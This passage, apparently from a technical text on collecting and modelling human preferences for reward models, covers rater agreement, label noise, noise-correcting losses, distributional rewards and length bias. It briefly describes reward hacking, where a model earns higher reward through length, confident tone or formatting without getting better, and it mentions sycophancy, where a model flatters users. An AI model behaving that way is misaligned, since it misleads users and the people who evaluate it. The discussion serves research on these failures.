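The majority of three judgements is wrong when at least two of them are wrong, which happens with probability $3e^2(1-e)+e^3$, or about 7%. On these assumptions, collecting three judgements instead of one removes more than half of the errors.

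Neither assumption is safe. The equation has a second solution, an error rate of 0.84, because raters who are usually wrong agree as often as raters who are usually right. Raters would also agree 73% of the time if nobody made a mistake but their preferences split 84% to 16% on every pair, and the majority vote would then remove a minority opinion.

Errors that raters share distort the calculation the most. Suppose that in 10% of pairs the more attractive answer contains a fault that everybody misses, like the aspirin in the fourth paragraph. All raters then agree on the worse answer in those pairs. If overall agreement is still 73%, they must agree on 70% of the remaining pairs, which implies an error rate of 18% on those remaining pairs.

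| | Independent errors only | A fault everybody misses in 10% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 73% | 73% |
| One rater is wrong | 16% | 27% |
| A majority of three is wrong | 7% | 18% |
| A majority of five is wrong | 3% | 14% |
| The majority of a very large group is wrong | close to 0% | 10% |

Adding raters cannot bring the error rate below 10%, and the agreement rate does not reveal the problem. In a real case, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check facts. The crowdworkers often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work, a fault that all raters will miss if none of them click on the links.

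### How often specialists agree

Specialists should miss fewer faults in their own field, but they do not necessarily agree with each other more. The largest recent evidence comes from HealthBench, where physicians decided whether a model's answer met a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions, made by 186 physicians across 29,511 cases. Nearly all cases had exactly two graders, who disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

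The physicians agreed 77.5% of the time and the contractors 73%, but these figures can't show which group was more consistent, because the physicians checked criteria while the contractors compared two answers. The physicians also judged 77% of the criteria met, and two people who said "met" that often at random would agree 65% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.36 if every case is treated as having two graders. HealthBench's own evaluation puts agreement between physicians lower, at 55% to 75%, probably because its measure gives met and unmet criteria equal weight.

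Differences in how readily physicians passed an answer accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the decisions, so correcting for a few harsh graders would remove little of the disagreement. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Borgohain and Mariathas identified missing information as one cause. In a separate process, physicians had marked which prompts lacked context or used ambiguous phrasing. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of those cases, compared with 13.4% where the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. A developer can act on this by adding the child's age, weight and other medicines to the fever question before anyone compares answers. This will not remove most of the disagreement, since the markings explained only about 3% of the variation.

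Vague answers seem to divide physicians as well. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical models, a group of 90 mostly junior physicians and a group of 45 mostly senior ones graded the same answers. Their agreement was substantial overall, but often weak for plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or which limits apply to a medicine. An answer that tells the parent to "see a doctor if she gets worse" would probably divide physicians too, and a guideline can settle whether it counts as naming the warning signs.

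No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not tell momentary mistakes from considered disagreements. They cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies and repeated their own diagnosis in only 53% of cases with atypia, a borderline finding. If physicians are as inconsistent when they grade chatbot answers, much of the apparent disagreement between them may come from individual physicians changing their own grades from one reading to the next.

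### Asking the same person again

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this kind of inconsistency in two datasets. In PRISM, people talked to language models and scored the answers on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (2026), designed to record disagreement, 100 people in the United States rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Both datasets consist of scores, which people give less consistently than comparisons, so preference pairs may show less inconsistency.

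The researchers first used a text-similarity program to find pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more. By that standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The PRISM count is probably too high, because in more than half of the 136 pairs the two answers differed, and different answers may deserve different scores.

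In 44 cases, the same person gave different scores to the same prompt and answer from the same model. The average gap was 35 points. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or as evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by hand and judged that 25 had no preference behind them, 14 reflected opinions made up on the spot, 4 came from confusion or inattention, and 1 was a real but unsettled view. These proportions depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions. For example, they put all 18 greetings and similar exchanges in the first group because they could not imagine a preference about them. The sample also contains only inconsistent cases, so it cannot show how common each type is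 among all ratings.

PluriHarms tested rewording with three pairs of prompts, each making the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's two harm ratings differed by more than 30 points. The largest gap was for a pair about tampering with a nuclear reactor. One version mentioned overriding boron controls and ignoring alarms, and the other mentioned raising the power output by changing boron levels with the automatic shutdown suppressed. One person rated the first 100 and the second 0. The researchers interpret this as a judgement constructed from surface wording. The person may instead not have known what boron does in a reactor and taken the second version for an ordinary engineering question. Large gaps were also more common for the two technical pairs (22% and 24%) than for a pair about the education of bank executives (5%), though hardly anyone found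 the bank pair harmful, which left less room for a gap.

To see what inconsistency does to the totals, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy. For each person $a$ and theme $t$ with at least five rated prompts, they computed

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{average variance of random sets of } a\text{'s ratings}}.$$

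Each random set has as many prompts as the theme. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary about as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. People with lower ratios tended to rate prompts as more harmful, with a correlation of −0.65. The paper's main result is that removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved mean ratings by about 13 points.

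Both numbers are probably larger than the effect of filtering. The gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators is 13.19 points. If a developer drops one of two equal halves, the overall mean moves by half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

The flips come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for "harmful". According to an appendix, 17 prompts flipped relative to the whole group's vote when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% could refer to the 17 prompts alone, which would mean the test covered about 91 prompts, or to both counts together, which would mean it covered about 150. In the second case, keeping the consistent half changed only 11% of the verdicts. The simulation had no random half for comparison, so chance may account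 for some of the flips. But independent mistakes would not produce a mean shift of 6.6 points in one direction.

### Whether filtering removes minority views

The ratio compares ratings of different prompts, so a person who draws careful distinctions can appear unreliable. Suppose two people rate five prompts about self-harm. One gives 90, 90, 85, 95 and 90. The other gives 95, 90, 40, 15 and 10, because the last three ask how to keep a relative safe. If their ratings on other themes are equally spread out, the second person gets the higher ratio, even if she would repeat every rating exactly. Her mean rating is also lower, at 50 compared with 90. A filter based on the ratio would tend to remove people like her and make the remaining group look stricter, which is the pattern Ghafouri and colleagues found.

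In defence of filtering, *PluriHarms* reports that race, sex, age, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological measures each had at most a small effect on the ratio among 97 annotators. A filter is therefore unlikely to exclude one of these groups by accident. But people who hold a minority view need not belong to the same demographic group, and in these data the ratio is closely tied to annotators' opinions of how harmful the prompts are. The paper also reports that predictions adapted to individual annotators were more accurate than predictions of a consensus, which would be hard to explain if the differences between people were only noise.

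A safer filter checks whether each expert gives the same answer when an item is repeated. An expert who always prefers the more cautious fever answer, while her four colleagues prefer the other, should stay in the data if she makes the same choice when the pair is shown again. An expert who sides with the majority but reverses herself on every third repeat is less reliable. Before removing anyone, the developer should compare the results with and without that person and read the prompts where the removal changes the majority choice. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

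### What the comparisons leave out

Even reliable experts can judge only what they are shown. InstructGPT's prompts came largely from customers trying out earlier versions in a web interface, and more than 96% of the dataset was in English. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to skip a prompt when the task was very unclear. This avoids choices that mean little, but it can also exclude unclear prompts from worried parents. The HealthBench results suggest that experts disagree most when context is missing.

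The contractors had not written the prompts either, so they had to infer what the user wanted. Anthropic avoided this by letting the person who wrote the prompt choose between the answers, but Lambert mentions a concern that this encourages sycophancy, where the model learns to flatter users or endorse their views.

The choice of answers to compare can also leave gaps in the data. Lambert advises using answers from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models answer in different ways and the reward model needs training on the kinds of answers it will score. In Anthropic's project, people who tried to provoke harmful answers had to choose the *more* harmful of two, and the conversation continued from that answer. The data therefore covered bad behaviour thoroughly but good responses to dangerous requests much less. Bai and colleagues believe that this made it difficult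 to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they recommend asking people to choose the better answer instead.

Rules for ties change both the data and the agreement rate. Bai and colleagues kept only comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed more than the weakest available preference. If raters have to choose, they will guess on pairs they find equal. If a fifth of all pairs are like that and raters choose between them at random, overall agreement of 73% means 79% agreement on the other pairs. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of models trained on public instruction data, gave half a point when only one of two raters called a tie, and reported agreement of 0.72. That figure is close to InstructGPT's 73% but measures something different.

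Raters may also lack the time or knowledge to find a fault. In *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, raters spent about three minutes on each pair, which is enough to compare two short replies but not to check every dose in ten thousand characters of medical advice. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, had 468 crowdworkers score 900 answers. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement, individual crowdworkers reached only 0.32 with the average of the others, while a language model reached 0.58 with the human average. When the researchers read the disputed cases, they tended to agree with the language model's scores and suspected that the crowdworkers had too little time or knowledge of the subject.

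More time doesn't always help. Ouyang and colleagues stopped asking whether an answer was "potentially harmful" because contractors had to speculate too much about how somebody would use the answer.

### A collection protocol

Suppose five paediatricians each judge 2,000 pairs of answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and preferably in a later session. Repeating 5% would add 500 judgements to the original 10,000. The plan below builds on this advice by adding checks for errors the experts share and for disagreement between them.

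| Check | In this project | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated pairs | 100 pairs per expert return in a later session | Slips or opinions made up on the spot |
| Swapped order | In half of the repeats, the answers change sides | An effect of position, if these repeats do worse than the rest |
| Reworded question | For 10% of pairs, some experts see a different wording | Choices that depend on the wording |
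| Common pairs | All five experts judge the same 200 pairs | Different readings or values, if each expert repeats her own choices |
| Planted faults | 50 pairs contain a serious error that a specialist has confirmed without time pressure | Errors that the experts share |
| "Equally good" and "cannot tell" | Two separate buttons on every pair | Missing context, or a subject outside the expert's field |
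| Recorded reasons | One sentence on each common or repeated pair, naming the passage that decided the choice | Different readings of the guideline |

The reworded question has to ask for the same thing as the original. "Which answer is more helpful?" can become "Which answer would serve this parent better?", but "Which answer is more helpful and complete?" adds a criterion. The planted faults should be hard to spot. *HREF* admitted raters who got at least nine of ten easy pairs right, which tests attention but is weak evidence that they would notice aspirin under a brand name.

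Ghafouri and colleagues consider 15 to 20 repeats per person enough to estimate consistency, but that is a small sample for deciding whether to exclude someone. With 20 repeats, an expert whose true consistency rate is 80% will often score anywhere between 60% and 95% by chance. With 100 repeats, the range narrows to about 72% to 88%.

The developer should collect judgements on a first batch of a few hundred pairs and read the experts' reasons before paying for the rest. If the reasons show that experts read a word in two different ways, the guideline needs a definition and an example, and the experts should judge those pairs again. Reasons can be rationalisations, as Lin and colleagues suspected of their experts' written criteria, so the developer should use them to look for misreadings, not to replace the experts' choices. Experts should not lose pay for pressing "cannot tell". If they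 press it often for one kind of prompt, those prompts need more context or a different specialist.

The final dataset should hold every individual choice with an anonymous code for the expert, along with ties, skipped prompts and repeats. If the developer stores only the majority verdict, nobody can later find out whether the outvoted paediatrician misread the question, held a different view of risk, or was the only one to notice the aspirin.

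## What random errors and disagreement do to the reward model

The Bradley–Terry loss treats every recorded choice the same, whether it was a slip or a considered opinion. Over thousands of comparisons, some slips and disagreements average out, some shrink the gaps between scores, and some lead the reward model to score the worse answer higher.

### Errors spread evenly over all pairs

Suppose experts would, on careful reading, prefer the short fever answer with probability $p$, and accidents flip a share $\varepsilon$ of all choices, whatever the pair. The dataset then shows the short answer winning with probability

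$$\tilde p=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tilde p-\tfrac12=(1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

With $p$ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the short answer wins 74% of the time. The best-fitting gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds, so it falls from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. The short answer still scores higher, and the second equation shows that every pair keeps its order as long as ε is below one half, because the flips pull the win rate towards 50% but never past it.

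Large gaps shrink more than small ones. With the same 20% of flips, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.57 and a true gap of 5 becomes 1.36. No learned gap can exceed 1.39, because even an answer that every expert prefers wins only 80% of its recorded comparisons. The reward model therefore scores a dangerous answer closer to a mediocre one than it should.

Flips also increase the number of comparisons the developer needs to tell which of two answers is better. For answers of nearly equal quality, a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number needed for the same confidence by about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. That factor is 2.8 at a flip rate of 20%, 6.3 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%.

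### Smaller scores act like a lower β

The policy that best trades the average score against the KL penalty has a known form:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}.$$

Only the product of β and the score matters, so halving every score has the same effect as halving β. If the base policy gives each fever answer half the time and β = 1, the trained policy gives the short answer 90% of the time with the clean scores and 74% with the noisy ones. Raising β to 2.1 restores the 90%, but it does not correct the other pairs exactly, since a true gap of 1 now acts like 1.20 and a true gap of 5 like 2.86. The higher β also strengthens any consistent faults in the scores.

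Some training methods are unaffected by the scale of the reward model's scores. Best-of-N sampling uses only their order. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, normally divides each score by the spread of scores among answers to the same prompt, which cancels any uniform change of scale. The scale matters again when a developer adds fixed amounts to the score. If noise has halved the learned gaps between scores, a penalty of 1 for breaking a rule is twice as large relative to those gaps.

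### Errors that depend on the pair

Experts usually make more mistakes on some topics than on others. Suppose careful experts would pick the better answer 90% of the time for both ordinary colds and drug interactions, but the actual experts flip 5% of those choices for colds and 35% for drug interactions. The fitted reward gap between the better and worse answers is then 1.82 for colds and 0.49 for drug interactions. As a result, training pushes the policy much less on drug interactions, where expertise mattered most, than on colds, which the experts found easy to judge.

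The order itself is at risk when errors favour one side. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a separate error rate for each direction and let both rates vary from case to case. Their data are single answers marked good or bad, but the same algebra applies to a pair. Let μ be the chance that a choice which should go to the short answer goes to the long one, and ν the chance of the opposite mistake. The recorded win rate of the short answer is

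$$\tilde p=(1-\mu-\nu)\,p+\nu.$$

If half of the experts who would choose the short answer miss the aspirin (μ = 0.5) and hardly anyone errs the other way (ν = 0.02), a true preference of 90% for the short answer appears as 45%, and the long answer scores 0.19 higher. If such pairs make up 5% of the dataset and every other choice is correct, only 2.3% of all choices are wrong. That dataset still gives the wrong order for aspirin, even though one with 20% of its choices flipped evenly across all pairs would give the right order everywhere. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to what a reward model will get wrong.

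### When a model of a judge beats the judge

Random errors partly cancel when a model is fitted to people's judgements, so the model can be more accurate than the people it imitates. Two early psychology studies found this. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, used the judgements of 29 clinicians who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on a personality test. He fitted a linear formula to each clinician's judgements. On average, the clinicians' judgements had a correlation of 0.28 with the actual diagnosis, and the formulas' predictions had a correlation of 0.31. Dawes (1971), in *A Case Study of Graduate Admissions*, found the same at the University of Oregon. An admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with how the faculty later rated the students, and a formula fitted to the committee's ratings correlated 0.25.

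A short calculation shows when this happens. Split a judge's ratings into the part a formula reproduces and the remainder, and let $R$ be the correlation between the formula and the judge. Then

$$\text{judge's accuracy}=R\times\text{formula's accuracy}+\sqrt{1-R^2}\times\text{remainder's accuracy},$$

where each accuracy is a correlation with the truth. Say $R$ = 0.8 and the formula's accuracy is 0.5. If the remainder is pure noise, the judge reaches only 0.40 and the formula wins. If the remainder correlates 0.2 with the truth, perhaps because the judge notices something the formula leaves out, the judge reaches 0.52 and wins. The calculation gives no protection against consistent error. A clinician who always gives too much weight to one test scale will have a formula that does the same.

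In *Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes and Corrigan (1974) raised a serious objection to the usual explanation. They gave the formulas random weights, keeping only the correct signs, and the formulas did about as well as the models of the judges, scoring 0.30 for the diagnoses and 0.39 for the students. Much of the advantage may come from combining sensible evidence consistently, and little from what the formula learned about the judge. A later meta-analysis, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), also found that models of judges were on the whole more accurate than the judges, especially where an objective criterion existed.

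A reward model has billions of parameters, so it can memorise individual judgements and may reproduce random errors that Goldberg's formulas, with about a dozen weights each, would smooth out. In the InstructGPT figures, two contractors agreed 73% of the time, and the reward model matched contractors' choices 72% of the time. If the contractors disagreed only because each made independent random errors, then each was wrong on 16% of pairs and right on 84%. The reward model would then be right on about 82%, because some of its mismatches with the contractors are their errors. On this rough estimate, it was nearly as accurate as a single contractor.

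### Disagreement that is not error

So far each pair has had one right answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study pairs that don't in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a choice but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is or which goal she has in mind.

Suppose answer A briefly tells a parent to give paracetamol, and answer B adds a table of doses by weight. Of the parents who compare them, 60% already know the dose and benefit slightly more from A, by 1 unit. The other 40% don't know it and benefit more from B, by 10 units. If each parent picks the answer that is better for them, A wins 60% of comparisons and its fitted score is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than B's. But A's average benefit relative to B is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4 units, so B is better on average. This assumes that benefits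 can be compared between parents, which some economists deny. More data of the same kind will only make the developer more confident that A is better.

Some randomness in the choices would help, because how often parents picked an option would then depend on how strongly they preferred it. If each parent chose with the Bradley–Terry probabilities for their own benefit, those who slightly prefer A would pick it only 73% of the time, while those who need B would almost always pick B. A would then win 44% of comparisons, and B would score 0.25 higher. Randomness is not always enough, though. If the 60% who prefer A did so by 3 units, A would score higher again, even though B would still have the larger average benefit.

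The result also depends on which other answers the developer includes. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under hidden context, fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average share of wins against the others. Suppose the developer adds answer C, which gives the same doses but makes them hard to find in a long paragraph. Parents who know the dose rank the answers A, B, C, and parents who don't know it rank them B, C, A.

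| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If the developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair, B now scores about 0.3 higher than A, even though no parent's preferences have changed and most still prefer A to B. The third answer happens to favour the option with the larger benefit here, but a different third answer could just as easily have favoured the other.

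### Experiments that add noise on purpose

Researchers can measure the damage from random errors by corrupting a known share of the labels. The most systematic early study of this in language models is *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024). They treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct and used it to choose between answers from a much smaller model, which summarised Reddit posts or replied in a dialogue. They then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the choices and trained the small model on the resulting data with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. The results therefore show how noise affects policies and are only indirect evidence about reward models.

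Below a noise rate of 30%, a ten-point increase in noise lowered the policy's win rate against its starting version by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Establishing an order takes more comparisons as noise rises, which would produce this pattern in a dataset of fixed size. At 45% noise the policy still beat its starting version more than half the time, but at 50% it did worse than before training.

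Gao, Alon and Metzler tried three kinds of noise: label flips that were equally likely for every pair, errors concentrated on closely matched pairs, and errors from adding random amounts to each answer's score. All three did similar harm at equal rates, so the researchers concluded that the rate of noise matters more than the type. They did not test errors that favour a particular kind of answer. A stronger KL penalty did not help and sometimes hurt, which is unsurprising if noise has already weakened the training signal. Keeping only the pairs that the large model scored far apart removed over half of the data, but it helped against the two kinds of noise that affect close pairs more. It did not help against uniform flips, and a developer with real data has no such reliable model to do the filtering.

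Later studies mostly keep to the mildest kind of error. *PLC-DPO* (2026) swaps the winner and loser in up to 30% of pairs from the public dataset UltraFeedback, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) swaps a fixed share of pairs chosen uniformly at random. Passing such a test shows that a method can handle errors that leave the overall order of responses intact. The original data also contain errors. If 16% of choices are already wrong and a researcher flips 20% at random, the true error rate is 0.16 + 0.20 − 2 × 0.16 × 0.20, or about 30%, because some flips undo earlier mistakes.

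In simulated robotics tasks, human choices can be checked against a known, programmed reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that people contradicted this reward in 60% of pairs in one dataset of a simulated hand handling a pen, and in 55% in another. The paper calls this noise, but people choosing at random would contradict the reward only half the time, so part of the disagreement probably comes from people judging something that the reward leaves out. When the researchers added artificial noise to tasks with a four-legged robot, every method performed worse as the noise rate approached 50%.

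### Estimated noise in public datasets

Estimates of how much noise real datasets contain depend on what researchers compare them with. Gao, Alon and Metzler collected earlier estimates, including one that 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' choices on a set of chatbot questions were noisy. Pan, Yang and colleagues estimated the noise in five datasets popular with developers in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (May 2026).

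| Dataset | Who judged | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

No one judged the flagged examples again. The researchers used Cleanlab, a program that compares each label with a model's prediction and flags the label if the model confidently predicts a different one. This finds labels that don't fit the pattern of the rest, but it misses a consistent bias, such as a judge always preferring long answers, because the bias is part of the pattern. UltraFeedback's 6% therefore doesn't prove that its labels are right.

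The two highest figures are doubtful. HH-RLHF and SHP consist of comparisons, while the researchers' method works on single answers labelled good or bad. They count 321,600 examples in HH-RLHF, about twice the 161,000 training pairs that Gao, Alon and Metzler report, which suggests that each pair was split into one "good" and one "bad" answer. An answer that beat a terrible rival may well be worse than one that lost to an excellent rival, and a program that checks each answer without its rival will flag one of the two labels as a mistake. The SHP figure also conflicts with other evidence. If 48% of its choices were random mistakes, no reward model could match more than about 52% of them, but Gao, Alon and Metzler cite one that matches about 74%.

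### Correcting the loss for known error rates

If the developer knows how often choices flip, she can change the loss so that the errors cancel on average. For a pair with the same flip rate in both directions, the corrected loss is

$$\tilde\ell=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_{\text{recorded}}-\varepsilon\,\ell_{\text{opposite}}}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

where $\ell_{\text{recorded}}$ is the ordinary loss for the recorded choice and $\ell_{\text{opposite}}$ the loss for the reverse. Suppose the network scores the short fever answer 1 higher, so the ordinary loss is 0.31 if the record favours the short answer and 1.31 if it favours the long one. With ε = 0.2, the corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. A careful expert prefers the short answer, but accidents turn 20% of her choices around. The average is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, exactly the loss without any errors. *CleanRM* uses the general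 version with a separate μ and ν for each example.

The method needs μ + ν to be below 1 and becomes unstable near that limit. At ε = 0.4, the formula divides by 0.2, which magnifies every chance fluctuation fivefold. The corrected loss also has no lower bound, so a network that memorises a pair can keep reducing it by widening the gap between the two scores. The developer therefore has to stop training early or restrain the scores in some other way.

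An older approach changes the prediction but not the loss. In their 2017 robot experiments, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, equivalent to a flip rate of 5%. The predicted probability then never exceeds 95%, and one careless choice cannot change the scores drastically.

Both corrections depend on error rates that can't be worked out from noisy labels alone. A recorded win rate of 74% could come from a true preference of 90% with 20% of labels flipped, 80% with 10% flipped, or 74% with none flipped. Having an expert judge the same pairs twice helps narrow this down, though it can't detect mistakes she makes every time. If she makes the same choice on 90% of repeats and her slips are independent, she probably flips about 5% of her labels by accident.

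*CleanRM* therefore sets aside a small set of trusted labels, 5% of the training data in its experiments. A second network estimates the error rates for each example. The researchers train it so that the corrected labels match the trusted labels on similar texts as closely as possible, using optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two collections with the smallest total difference between matched items. They tested this on three datasets after flipping labels with a probability that varied by example. They measured performance with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. On HelpSteer, ordinary training scored −0.19, correction with a single error rate for all examples scored 0.10, and correction with separate rates scored 0.34.

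The gain carried over to policies trained with GRPO. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.67 for safety after training on the uncorrected reward and 0.79 after training on the corrected one. No policy was trained on clean labels for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the damage the correction repaired. The three safety tests consist of harmful or manipulative requests, so a policy can do well on them by refusing too much.

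A bigger problem is deciding what counts as an error. *CleanRM* illustrates noise with two suitable replies, one practical and one comforting, and takes the practical one as the true preference. Raters who value comfort are then counted as a source of noise. In the dosing table example, a developer who assumed a flip rate of 30% would "correct" the 60% majority for the brief answer to 75%, giving even less weight to the preferences of parents who need the table.

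Dropping suspicious labels has the same weakness. The method in the May 2026 optimal-transport paper drops the examples whose labels clash most with those of similar texts, removing a share equal to the estimated noise rate. Reward models trained this way predicted clean test labels better than those trained with any other method the paper tested. But the researchers acknowledge that the method assumes correct labels agree with those of similar texts. If an expert approved aspirin for a child with Kawasaki disease, that label would clash with hundreds of labels against aspirin for feverish children, and the filter could remove the exception that the reward model needed to learn.

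Trusted labels can also correct a large number of cheap labels from a language model. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, have people and a language model judge some of the same examples, and use the difference to offset the model's consistent errors elsewhere. With few human labels, this difference is itself unreliable, so they apply only part of the correction. In the limit of very many machine labels, the best share is

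$$a=\frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n}.$$

Here $B$ is the size of the bias that the language model's labels introduce into a training step, $n$ is the number of human labels in that step, and $S$ is the variation in the human labels' signal that the language model's labels can't predict. With $B^2$ = 0.01 and $S$ = 1, it makes sense to apply 9% of the correction with ten human labels and 91% with a thousand. The remaining bias stays in the reward. Leaving it there may be statistically sound but still a bad choice if the bias concerns medicines.

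### Recording how strong a preference is

Grades address a different loss of information, which is how strongly each parent prefers an answer. If the 60% who prefer answer A marked it "slightly better", the 40% who prefer answer B marked it "much better", and the developer gave these choices weights of 1 and 3, the fitted gap would be ln(0.6 × 1 / (0.4 × 3)) = −0.69, in favour of B. The result depends on the weights, however, and developers have mostly picked them by hand. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) list three common methods: demanding a larger score gap for strong preferences, multiplying the loss on strong preferences, or replacing each grade with an assumed probability such as 95% or 75%. They propose learning the boundaries between grades from the data together with the scores.

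On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rank answer pairs correctly, one variant of this method had the best average in three of six combinations of base model and dataset. Older methods did better in the other three. With Llama 3.1 trained on HelpSteer2, the best variant scored 0.84, against 0.80 for the best older method. It also made 35% fewer errors than ordinary Bradley–Terry training, and its average error was 87% smaller in reward points. The 87% figure is less meaningful because reward scores have no fixed unit, and the researchers' penalty on large boundaries during training may have shrunk the whole scale.

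Afsharrad and colleagues also corrupted the grades. Moving labels by one grade did little harm, even when they moved every label. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random grades left the reward model as good as before. Replacing half made it worse, but it still learned something useful. On a seven-grade scale, three in seven random grades fall on the opposite side from the original label, so replacing half of the labels reverses about 21% of the choices. They tested only the reward model, not a policy trained with it. Training on grades also assumes that "much better" means roughly the same to different people. A cautious expert who never uses the ends of the scale will have less influence than a colleague who uses them freely.

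### Predicting a spread of scores

A single score per answer cannot reproduce the win rates in the three-answer example. The best fit predicts that A beats C 78% of the time and B beats C 82% of the time, but the true figures are 60% and 100%. A developer can look for such misfits by comparing predicted and recorded win rates for groups of similar answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each answer, for instance by predicting a mean and a variance. A wide distribution for A can represent disagreement between parents who rank it first and parents who rank it last.

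"Distributional Preference Learning" trains a reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. It applies this method to HH-RLHF, where some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but the data doesn't record which goal each rater had. Answers that complied with harmful requests could receive widely spread scores. Ranking answers by a low point of the distribution instead of the average made the reward model less likely to favour such answers.

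A distribution fitted to plain choices still doesn't directly measure benefit. It can show that parents disagree about the brief answer, but choices alone don't establish that one group gains 1 unit and the other loses 10. The developer also has to decide which part of the distribution to use as the reward. Using the average lets a large gain for some people outweigh a small loss for others, while using a low point protects whoever likes the answer least, including a rater who misread it.

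## How length, tone and agreement enter the reward, and how to test for them

Length, headings, a confident tone and agreement with the user are surface cues when they predict approval without making an answer better. Raters' preference for long answers biases their ratings in the same direction each time, so the bias does not average out as random mistakes do.

### Two routes into the reward

A cue such as length can enter the reward through the raters. If tired paediatricians tend to pick whichever answer looks more thorough, a reward model that predicts their choices well must also favour answers that look thorough.

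A cue can also enter through the data, even if the raters judge quality well. Suppose careful experts ignore length, but the better answer in their pairs is usually the longer one, because a model with more information about fever writes more about it. The network can predict the experts' choices by detecting that aspirin is dangerous for this child, or more easily by measuring how long each answer is. Both lower the loss, so the network will usually rely on a mixture. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an authoritative tone and formatting as cues of this kind, which are easy to learn and regularly followed by approval.

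A linear example shows the damage. Suppose the fitted score is

$$r = q + 0.3\,\ell,$$

where $q$ is quality and $\ell$ is length in units of 100 words. In the training pairs, the answers differ by one unit of quality and by at most one unit of length. Length can then shift the comparison by no more than 0.3, so the reward model ranks every pair correctly. It will also pass a test on new pairs of the same kind. But if an answer is one unit worse and four units longer, the difference in score is −1 + 0.3 × 4 = 0.2, and the worse answer wins.

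Suppose the short fever answer has 80 words and the long one has 480, and the aspirin advice makes the long one a unit worse in quality. The long answer still scores 0.2 higher. If the advice lowers quality by three units, the long answer needs more than 1,000 extra words to score higher. Real reward models need not be linear. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding that the link between length and score flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens, or about 75 English words, so later paragraphs may add less to the score than they do in this example.

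Either route can produce the weight of 0.3. If raters give length 0.3 times as much weight as quality, the network copies them. If raters ignore length, the weight depends on how well the network reads quality. Measure differences in quality and length in standard deviations, let $\rho$ be the correlation between them across the training pairs, and let $s^2$ be the variance of the network's error in reading quality. If all three quantities follow normal distributions and the errors are independent of the rest, the best-fitting weight on length, relative to the weight on the network's reading of quality, is

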